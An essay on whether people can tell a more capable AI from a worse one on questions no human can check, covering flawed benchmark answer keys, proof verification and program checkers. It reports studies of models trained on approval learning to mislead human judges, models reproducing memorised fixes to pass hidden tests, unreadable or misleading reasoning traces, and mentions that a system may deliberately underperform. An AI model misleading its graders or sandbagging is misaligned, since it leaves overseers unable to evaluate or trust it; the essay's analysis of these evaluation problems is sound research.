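# Whether we can judge that an AI system has become more intelligent when it solves questions beyond human grasp

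## What makes a question beyond human grasp, and what would "more intelligent" mean there?

Researchers measure the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by asking it questions and counting how many of its answers match ones that people already trust. This method works only while somebody knows the right answers or can recognise them on sight. In 2026 the strongest systems began to produce results, mostly in mathematics, that very few people can check and perhaps nobody understands. If that continues, a system that has improved and a system that has gone wrong may both produce answers that no human can judge.

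The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem depicted this predicament in *Golem XIV*, the last piece in *Imaginary Magnitude*, his collection about books that do not exist. A computer far above human intellect gives a final lecture and then falls silent for good. Part of the public dismisses the lecture as the raving of a decaying mind. The narrator leans towards thinking the machine left deliberately, but concedes years later that it remains a mystery whether it set out for somewhere higher or "came to a bad end".

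### From a score to a claim about intelligence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare systems. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as a chain from dataset to answer key to grading. People usually write both the questions and the answers, and the reference answer counts as correct by design.

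A benchmark's answer key can be wrong, even when it is designed to match the ground truth. The answer key is the set of answers that the grader marks against, while the ground truth is the set of answers that are correct, whether or not anyone knows them. FrontierMath is an example of a benchmark where the two differed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built it with professional mathematicians. For its hardest level, Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers each did a few weeks of research and turned the result into one question that a program could mark. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI found more errors in the benchmark than anyone had expected. Epoch AI then had two models screen the problems for possible errors and mathematicians review them. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems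 and removed 7, which left 43 of the original 50. Until June 2026, a system could therefore lose marks for correct answers to some of these problems.

A workable definition of "more intelligent" is "able to correctly solve more, harder and more varied problems, beyond those in the test". The score matters mainly as evidence about those other problems, because the 43 in the test are of little interest in themselves. Suppose a system would correctly answer a share *p* of all the questions in some field. If a benchmark draws *n* questions fairly from that field, and the key is right, the score estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). With 43 questions and *p* at one half, that is about 7.6 percentage points, so two systems a few points apart may well be equally good.

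That formula accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. The inference also assumes that the system reached its answers by using the ability in question. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, told 量子位 that AI systems used to find numerical shortcuts to such answers, whereas the latest solution was fairly close to his own. A correct answer reached by a shortcut earns the same mark but is weaker evidence of the ability.

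The comparison also needs controls. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that an internal model had disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry, many readers concluded that the model was smarter than its predecessors. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, objected that nobody had shown that earlier models could not do the same, and that a mathematician had managed to get the result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. The result might instead be explained by a long search across many open problems, better prompting, or one unusually easy problem. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, gathered similar evidence about a later batch of results. Two older models also proved one of the ten results once people knew where to direct them, and an OpenAI researcher acknowledged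 that the company had tried other major problems without success. Without a count of such failures, a list of successes does not give a success rate.

So the inference is fragile even where people can mark every answer. Where they cannot, the meaning of "more intelligent" changes less than one might expect. Whether an answer is correct depends on the ground truth, not on anyone's ability to see it. One system can therefore be more intelligent than another on questions that no person can mark, just as one crate can be heavier than another when there is no scale to weigh them.

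Two words in the definition, "harder" and "more", are difficult to apply to questions beyond human grasp. "Harder" usually means harder for people, and examiners measure it by how many candidates fail or how long an expert needs. Those measures can't rank questions that every person fails. "More" is clear only if one system solves everything the other solves and something else as well. If each solves problems that the other misses, somebody has to weigh the problems against each other, which normally requires understanding them. The definition also doesn't apply to questions that lack a correct answer, such as which of two poems is better.

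### Five ways to be out of reach

"Beyond human grasp" lumps together situations that differ a good deal in how much trouble they cause.

The mildest kind of question beyond human grasp is one whose answer people cannot find but can check quickly. An example is finding the two large primes that somebody multiplied to make a six-hundred-digit number. No publicly known method can recover the primes in a reasonable time on existing computers, but a laptop can check a proposed pair in an instant by multiplying them. Whether answers that are easy to check are always easy to find is a famous open problem called P versus NP, which *'Proof by intimidation'* in Live Science counts among the questions with the most practical consequences. People can still measure whether an AI system solves questions like the factoring one, because they can check its answer without knowing it in advance.

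Checking can also be possible in principle but too much work to be practical. A mathematician must read an ordinary written proof line by line to verify it, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls "extremely labor intensive". In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once. Experts found impressive work among them, along with errors and unreadable text, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report. A specialist might be able to check any one manuscript, but the whole set may be too much, and so may a single very long text. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics. The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, reported that the proof runs to 1,147 pages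 and that a committee of five physicists, who "would like to be convinced that it is correct", is holding it back until they are.

Readers used to save some of this work by relying on how well an argument was written. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, but that AI has made this signal unreliable because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Each argument therefore takes more work to check, and there are also more arguments to check.

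In other cases a machine can check the answer, but people still cannot follow why it holds. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The Hindustan Times, in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, reported that he published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each logical step, and that the organisation behind Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. A week after that, Vedomosti still described the claim as under assessment. People have good reason to believe the proof is correct, but they do not have what a mathematician would call an explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

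A huge formal proof may have a short equivalent in ordinary prose. Epoch AI notes that the disproof of Erdős's geometry conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the prose could cite a deep theorem that had to be derived in the Lean version.

Then there are answers that people can neither check nor follow. The nearest thing to a current example is a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to Vedomosti, Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that it settled a point that simplified his own research, and told the *Financial Times* that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet. A second summary of the same report, mosregtoday.ru's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, identifies the result as a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem of geometry, and adds that the proof has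 not yet passed verification. The example is weak in that a few months of work, or a translation into Lean, could move it into one of the milder groups. Until that happens, Kim has to decide whether to build on a result that he can neither confirm nor refute.

The extreme case is a question that people cannot even understand. Nobody can give an example, because stating the question and understanding what it asks would show that people can understand it. Examples for other species are easy to find. Lem's Golem points out that a chimpanzee can recognize a man as a keeper, a runner or a juggler, but never as a mathematician or a priest.

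Marro and colleagues have a name for the situation in which these difficulties overwhelm ordinary testing. They define the *post-comprehension regime* as one where current ways of benchmarking cannot measure any significant improvement in the best language models, and where at least one of four conditions holds:

- A1: people cannot reliably produce questions at the frontier.
- A2: ground truth is unavailable, because people cannot practically verify even a reference answer that a model proposes.
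- A3: nobody can feasibly evaluate an answer as a whole.
- A4: difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a real challenge from an ambiguous or badly posed question.

They then propose comparing models by having people rule on small disputed claims. The four conditions describe an examiner's task, while the five cases describe what people can do with an answer, so the two lists match only roughly, as follows.

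| What people can do | Example | Conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot find the answer, can check it quickly | Prime factors of a very large number | None |
| Can check it only at prohibitive cost | Hundreds of manuscripts; a 1,147-page proof | A3, and A2 in practice |
| Can have a machine check it, cannot follow why it holds | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean | A3 for human readers; the machine's verdict relieves A2 |
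| Can neither check nor follow it | Special case of the Hodge conjecture, for now | A2 and A3; A4 threatens |
| Cannot understand the question | None that anyone can state | All four |

The entry for machine checking needs a qualification. As Marro and colleagues acknowledge, formal tools ease the problem without removing it, because somebody still has to understand what the tool does and confirm that its input states the intended question. A4 already matters in ordinary cases. If no system ever gets a problem "right", the problem may be very hard or the answer key may be wrong, and before the audit of FrontierMath, the scores alone could not have settled which.

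### Is any question closed to the human mind?

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case for decades, and Colin McGinn gave it its standard definition in a 1989 article on the mind–body problem. A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its procedures for forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp something that is closed to a rat. McGinn thought that people are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. On his view, the property is still natural and the explanation is still real, and another kind of mind might find it obvious.

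Noam Chomsky had drawn a related distinction in the 1970s between *problems*, which human cognitive capacities equip people to solve, and *mysteries*, which lie outside those capacities. He often gives the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires it to turn at every prime number. He argues from biology that an endowment that lets a creature develop in one way prevents it from developing in others. The genes that give a human embryo arms, for instance, also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, a child learns a human language very quickly because its mind is already disposed towards languages of that kind, and the same disposition should make other conceivable languages hard or impossible for it to learn. Chomsky sees no reason why the capacity to form scientific theories should be the only biological capacity without limits.

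In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett attacked the comparison with animals. He argued that a monkey that cannot grasp what an electron is cannot grasp the question either, so it is not baffled. People can at least formulate the questions that supposedly defeat them, and language lets them keep combining ideas into new ones. His argument seems right against the analogy but less decisive against the thesis that some questions are beyond human grasp. McGinn's own candidate is a question that people can ask but whose answer needs concepts they cannot form, and being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand its answer.

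In 2017, Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry drew a more useful distinction between a mind that cannot represent a true theory at all and one that can represent, test and use the theory but never finds it intuitive. Humans are arguably already in the second position with quantum mechanics. In Vlerick and Boudry's view, much of the evidence for human limits concerns intuition and does not show that the theories themselves are out of reach.

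The physicist David Deutsch wholly disagrees with McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls human beings *universal explainers*, meaning that people can in principle understand whatever any other entity can explain. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Brains are physical objects whose workings such a machine could reproduce, so two minds that are both universal can differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with paper and machines. Deutsch thinks that believing in something human explanation can never reach amounts to believing in the supernatural.

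Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. A clerk with a rule book could correctly execute every step of a program that proves a theorem without knowing what the theorem was about. Deutsch can reply that understanding is a kind of computation that human brains already perform and could perform on any subject. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute, and universality in Turing's sense does not establish it. Chomsky's argument is also incomplete, because general facts about biology cannot identify any particular question as a mystery.

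Unlimited progress would not settle whether some questions are beyond human grasp. Lem illustrates this through his Golem, which tells its audience that human beings may learn without limit, "but only in a human way". The even numbers go on forever but never include seven. Similarly, a species might keep making discoveries for as long as it exists and still never arrive at some particular truth.

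The evidence so far leaves open whether any explanation is beyond human understanding, but the problem of measurement exists either way. Deutsch argues that people could understand any explanation *eventually*, with enough time and memory, but an examiner has to reach a verdict this year and within a budget. Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 working days, and a reader going at that pace would understand nothing. Deutsch's remedy for a slow brain is to give it better machines. That is sensible advice for a scientist, but an examiner who follows it may be relying on the very systems being tested.

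Writing better proofs would not remove this problem. Suppose that, for some standard set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, a computable rule could take the length of any provable statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A machine could then decide whether any statement had a proof by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no machine can decide this, so no such rule exists. Some short, intelligible statements therefore have shortest proofs longer than any limit we could compute in advance from the statement's length. Stronger axioms shorten some of these proofs, but then we have to argue about whether to accept the axioms. A person can fully understand such a question and still be unable to tell whether an answer is correct.

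### How near this is

The best figures come from mathematics. In September 2026, 量子位 reported that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 of FrontierMath saturated, meaning its problems no longer separate the best systems. When the tier opened in July 2025, the top score was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI based its declaration on the combined attempts of all models, and no single system had a perfect record. Even so, a better successor would have almost no room to show improvement on this test.

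Most of that rise happened within 2026. The Decoder reports in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10% on Tier 4 early in the year and its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% some months later, though the June revision of the problems may account for part of the gap. Scores have risen as steeply over the longer term. Mint reports in *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test on which children aged nine to twelve had scored 60%.

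Saturation alone does not put mathematics in the post-comprehension regime. People wrote the Tier 4 questions, know the answers and could correct the answer key when it was wrong. They have, however, run out of questions that are both hard for the best systems and already answered by somebody.

Unanswered questions remain plentiful. Epoch AI responded with a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by Erdős, each in a form that Lean can check, and gave five models one attempt at every problem with a budget of $300. Astra solved 2 and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with Astra, under looser conditions and at a total cost of more than $220,000, raised the number solved to 5. Erdős died in 1996, and his problems still distinguish between the systems of 2026. This is evidence against A1 in its bare form, although a difference of two problems is a weak basis for a ranking.

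The same exercise has no answer key. Every mark in it rests on a formal proof that a program has accepted, and Epoch AI is still waiting for mathematicians to digest the five solutions. Marro and colleagues wrote that people can no longer reliably generate verified, challenging questions with known answers, which now looks about right for the best systems in mathematics. Some results are already impractical to check, and machines have checked others that nobody can follow. There have also been proofs that nobody could either check or follow, at least for some months.

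There is no comparable sign of questions that people cannot understand. Every result that the laboratories announced in 2026 answers a question that human mathematicians had asked. Vedomosti reports that Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London and Kim's supervisor, called the Riemann proof in large part a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.

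## Why can a better system and a worse one look the same?

People still pose the questions, but for some of them nobody can vouch for an answer any longer. A short argument concludes that people then lose the ability to rank systems on those questions:

1. People rank systems by score, and a score is the share of a system's answers that a grader accepts.
2. On questions beyond human grasp the grader is sometimes wrong, and nobody knows on which questions.
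3. Wherever the grader is wrong, a correct answer loses its mark and an incorrect answer may gain one.
4. Two systems can therefore have the same score although one gives many more correct answers, and the better one can even score lower.
5. People have no other evidence that would separate the two systems on these questions.
6. So on these questions people cannot tell the better system from the worse one.

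Premise 5 is the easiest to attack, and most proposals for testing very capable systems are attempts to supply the missing evidence. Step 4 is only the claim that scores *can* mislead, not that they usually do.

### An exam with a faulty key

Suppose an exam has 1,000 yes/no questions and the answer key is right on 900 of them. A perfect system agrees with the key on those 900 and disagrees on the other 100, so it scores 90%. A second system copies the key but flips a random tenth of the answers, so it also scores 90%. However, it is right on only about 82% of the questions: about 810 where it copied a correct answer and about 10 where it flipped a wrong one. A third system copies the key exactly, including the errors. It scores 100%, more than the perfect system, but is right on only 90% of the questions.

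The range of possibilities is even wider. A system that scores 90% disagrees with the key on 100 questions. The system is perfect if the key is wrong on all of those, but it has only 800 correct answers if the key is right on all of them. In general, when the key is right on a share *h* of the questions and a system agrees with it on a share *a*, the share the system gets right is between |*a* + *h* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *h*|. That is 80% to 100% when both are 0.9, and 0% to 100% when both are 0.5.

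Copying is the main reason the two systems look the same in this example. A system that had never seen the key, was right on 82% of the questions and made errors unrelated to the key's would score about 76%, well below the perfect system's 90%.

The general formula for such cases is simple. Let *m* be the share of questions that the system gets right, and suppose that the system and the key err independently. They agree when both are right, on a share *hm* of the questions. They also agree when both are wrong, on a share (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*), because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Adding the two gives:

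agreement = (1 − *h*) + *m*(2*h* − 1)

When *h* is above one half, 2*h* − 1 is positive, so a better system has a higher expected score. An examiner can then rank systems without knowing *h*, but needs *h* to work out *m* from a score. A poor key makes the differences between expected scores smaller, so the examiner needs more questions to detect them. The table shows how many questions each system must answer to give the examiner an 80% chance of distinguishing *m* = 0.8 from *m* = 0.9 at the 5% significance level (two-sided). It assumes that each system answers a separate set of questions; giving both the same set would usually reduce the number needed.

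| Accuracy of the key (*h*) | Expected score at *m* = 0.8 | Expected score at *m* = 0.9 | Questions per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 80% | 90% | about 200 |
| 0.90 | 74% | 82% | about 420 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 70% | about 1,400 |
| 0.55 | 53% | 54% | about 39,000 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

At *h* = 0.5, the key is no better than coin tosses and the score carries no information. Below 0.5, the ranking reverses. This could happen with questions whose obvious answer is wrong, if everyone who worked on the key accepted that answer.

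A bad answer key does less harm when questions have open-ended answers. If the answer is a particular large integer, a key and a system that err independently will almost never give the same wrong integer, so the expected score is close to *hm*. A bad key then lowers every score in the same proportion, and the ranking of the systems stays the same for any *h* above zero.

So if the errors are independent, the argument is weaker than the exam makes it look, but there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including its mistakes, so a model may share a misconception with the person who wrote the answer key. Different models also tend to make the same errors, so the same problem can arise when one model writes the answer key for another.

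### Faulty keys in actual use

FrontierMath had errors beyond its hardest tier. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. A month later, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by a digital agency, reports that correcting the answer key raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly intact, despite the high error rate. Because FrontierMath asks for open-ended answers, we would expect roughly this result if the errors in the key had little to do with the models' errors.

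A better system and a worse one can both fail a problem if its tests reject correct solutions. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and marks its fix by running tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in this version, published in 2024, from 1,699 candidates, each of which three engineers had reviewed independently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. According to the summary, at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, though the detailed breakdown also counts faults in the problem description. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not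 appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

These 138 problems are not a random sample, because OpenAI picked problems on which its model often failed. Of the 138, 82 are faulty, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the other 362. A flawless programmer who did not know the hidden requirements might therefore score only around 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Choosing problems the model often failed also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, since those tests produce passes.

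The audit found a real example of a system that copies the key. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling, in its written reasoning, information about a later release of the software. OpenAI then found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. A model that had never seen this material could write an equally good fix and still fail the tests.

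An examiner who knows how accurate the key is can catch some of this. In the yes/no exam, any system that scores above 90% must share some of the key's errors. The same reasoning applies to SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement and then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. By then the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then at least a tenth of all the tasks are broken ones that the top model passed. The model may have guessed or remembered the unstated requirements. It may also have benefited from tests that let incomplete fixes through, which human reviewers picked as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks. The pass rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

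OpenAI is somewhat reassured that better models make such flaws easier to find, because they can inspect tests and failed attempts on a scale that would be impractical for people. That seems right for software and FrontierMath, but in both cases experts reviewed what the models had flagged. Nobody can do that review for questions beyond human grasp, and a model that corrects the answer key may introduce errors that the next model shares.

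### A cancer that doctors cannot see

In the software audits, people eventually noticed that correct answers were losing marks. David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* describes a medical case in which they might not notice. A system detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see any. Doctors wrote the answer key, so it lists the patient as healthy. The system therefore loses marks for detecting cancer that humans miss, and scores worse than they do.

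Suppose that doctors find 50 cancers in 1,000 scans, and that ten more patients have an early cancer that no doctor can see. One system finds all 60. Another finds the 50 and raises false alarms about ten healthy people. If the doctors' findings are used as the answer key, both systems disagree with it on ten scans and score 99%. Yet the first has made no mistakes, while the second has made twenty, because it also missed the ten early cancers. A third system that reproduces the doctors' judgements scores 100%.

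Premise 5 is false here, at least in the long run. Manheim notes that the ten patients may develop a cancer that doctors can diagnose a year later, and anyone who then checks the predictions against the diagnoses will discover which system was right. He thinks it unlikely that anybody will check. The problem is hospitals' habits more than the limits of knowledge, and a hospital could fix it by keeping the predictions and following up the patients.

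The problem in his other medical example is harder to fix. If a system correctly recommends a drug that doctors believe will harm the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it, just as grandmasters grading a chess engine's moves would sometimes have rejected the winning one. Nobody then learns what the drug would have done. Unlike a prediction about a scan, which can be recorded and checked later, a treatment recommendation can be tested only if somebody acts on advice that looks bad.

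### Graders who approve wrong answers

Much of what language models now produce has no answer key, so people have to judge each answer themselves. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out that most people can spot an error in a first-grader's mathematics, but few can spot one in doctoral-level work. Similarly, a reader can dismiss at a glance a book summary that is gibberish, but has to read the book to check a coherent one. As systems improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are hard to notice.

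Training may make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted approval. This adjustment can raise approval by making answers correct more often or by making wrong answers more convincing.

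In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the second effect. They trained small models by RLHF on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. People then judged answers from before and after the training without being told which was which. The 35 judges of the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. The ten judges of the programs, who were engineering and computer science students, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could score the accuracy of both the models and the judges.

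| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the second row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. But the wrong programs now tended to pass the few tests a judge would think of, and their tangled code made the faults harder to find by reading.

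For a while this was the standard demonstration that training on approval teaches models to fool people. Then Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that it cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of the reading examples the model lacked the information to work out the answer. The reward model was never given the passages. A model trained this way cannot learn to be right, so it can earn more reward only by arguing persuasively. They also found a milder fault in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts lost their endings. When they reran the first of the three set-ups with a newer model, full passages and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward and accuracy went up together. They had the resources to test only this set-up and did not repeat the study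 with human judges.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges do not have time to read everything either. But the paper had not mentioned this and had presented the whole procedure as standard practice. The critics seem to have the stronger case. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and report that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

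The faulty set-up may be more relevant than the corrected one to questions beyond human grasp. A reward model that has never seen the passage can judge an argument only by how convincing it sounds, much like a person who judges a proof without understanding the subject. The analogy is imperfect because the model being trained in the experiment usually lacked the information too, whereas a system with abilities beyond ours could give the right answer. The corrected experiment doesn't test whether training would push such a system to give the right answer when it gets no more approval than a plausible wrong one.

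### Reading the reasoning instead

Current models write out their intermediate reasoning, often called a trace, before they answer. If better systems reliably wrote traces that read better, people could judge the systems by their traces, and premise 5 would fail. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some reason to doubt that better systems do this.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much a strong model's reasoning trace helps a weak one. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admissions tests. They then gave two small models progressively longer opening parts of traces from problems that all the large models had answered correctly, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. A small model can't follow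 a trace that skips steps, so its average accuracy over all the cut-off points is low.

Among the twelve models, the more accurate ones tended to have less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, and came eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both at 70%, were among the four most accurate and came first and third for helpfulness. This weak tendency across different models doesn't establish that any one model becomes harder to follow as it improves, and a text that helps a small model may not be readable to a person.

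More direct evidence about training comes from *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme. The researchers trained distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models that imitate it) on mathematics problems under various conditions. Several of these conditions produced high accuracy together with strange traces that contained nonsensical tokens, especially at high sampling temperatures, where the model picks its next word more randomly. Anyone who judged such a model by its trace would think it was broken, although its answers were mostly correct. Whether or not the nonsense contributed to those answers, training that rewards only the final answer does little to remove it.

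Traces can also mislead because they can be coherent whether or not they are right. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers and machine-learning training runs and explain their choices, then compared the explanations with measured results. In the domain where the models could observe little of what drove the outcome, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other domain, the explanations were right more often than the actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both, so a reader could not have told from the text which situation applied. This undermines the assumption that a system which explains itself well must know what it is doing, though the evidence covers only two narrow domains, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point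 swing between them runs from 33 to 91 points.

A system may also hide its ability by answering worse than it could, so a low score is no more conclusive than a high one.

### Is a difference that nobody can detect a difference?

One could reject the problem by arguing that if no test can tell two systems apart, calling one of them more intelligent adds nothing, and there is no hidden fact for the examiners to miss. This objection goes back to the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s, who held that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on whether it is true.

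The positivists were careful about the word "possible". In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer discussed the statement that there are mountains on the far side of the Moon. Nobody could check it then, because no rocket could make the trip. Ayer still counted it as meaningful, since he knew what observations would settle it if he could make them. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.

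Most of the cases above are like Ayer's mountains, in that a later test could reveal what we can't check now. The system that finds the ten early cancers differs from the one that raises ten false alarms, and the patients' health will show this within a few years. FrontierMath is a clearer example because the later test has already happened. When Epoch AI corrected the answer key, a model whose correct answers had been marked wrong would have scored higher without becoming more intelligent, so ability must be more than what the current test can show.

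The objection is stronger for questions that no observation or proof could ever settle. The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that we have no right to assume that answers to such questions are either true or false. If he was right, two systems that give opposite answers to one of them do not differ in correctness, and the working definition of "more intelligent" does not rank them on that question. Someone who makes the argument from indistinguishability can concede this and lose little, because observation or proof could settle whether a patient has a tumour or whether a program meets its specification on a given input.

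Comparing two systems is meaningful because a later test could settle which is better, but an examiner who has to choose between them today still cannot tell. The wait depends on the subject. It might be a year for a tumour, but nobody can give a date for a disputed proof.

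## Can we check an answer that we do not understand?

Sometimes a system can supply extra material with its answer that lets a less capable examiner check it immediately. Computer scientists call this material a *certificate*. In the earlier factoring example, the two primes are a certificate that the large number is not prime. How much certificates help with questions beyond human grasp depends on which answers a system can certify.

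### Checking a product without multiplying

Multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with *n* rows each takes *n*³ multiplications by the school method. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product that takes much less computation, because the checker never has to multiply the two matrices together. To check a claim that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the checker makes a column *r* of random 0s and 1s and calculates *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), then *Cr*. If the claim is true, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are equal.

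Take *A* = [[1,2],[3,4]] and *B* = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The true product is [[19,22],[43,50]], but suppose a system claims [[19,22],[43,51]]. There are four possible columns of 0s and 1s:

| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,94) | Error exposed |
| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (22,51) | Error exposed |
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (19,43) | Error missed |
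| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | Error missed |

A random column misses this error half the time, and it misses any false product at most half the time. Let *D* be the difference between the true product and the claimed one, and suppose that *D* has a non-zero entry *d* in row *i* and column *j*. If every other entry of the random column *r* is fixed, switching the *j*-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the *i*-th entry of *Dr* by *d*, so at least one of these two equally likely choices makes it non-zero and exposes the error. Twenty independent rounds all miss the error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, those rounds take about six billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the school method.

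The guarantee comes from the checker's coin tosses, so it holds however clever or dishonest the source of the product is. But the source must commit to *C* before *r* is revealed. If it could predict that the checker would use only (1,0), it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass.

### Questioning a stronger party

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended this idea to *program checkers*. A checker receives a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs of its choice. If the program is right on every input, the checker must almost always accept. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must almost always reject. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may do either, so its acceptance is evidence only that the one answer is right.

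In one of their examples, the problem is to decide whether two networks of points and links are the same network with the points renamed. A list of which point corresponds to which would prove a "yes", but a "no" seems to have no such proof, since two networks of 100 points have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible renamings to rule out. To test a "no", the checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles its names and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks really differ, a correct program always gives the right answer. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the risk of accepting a wrong "no" to less than one in a million.

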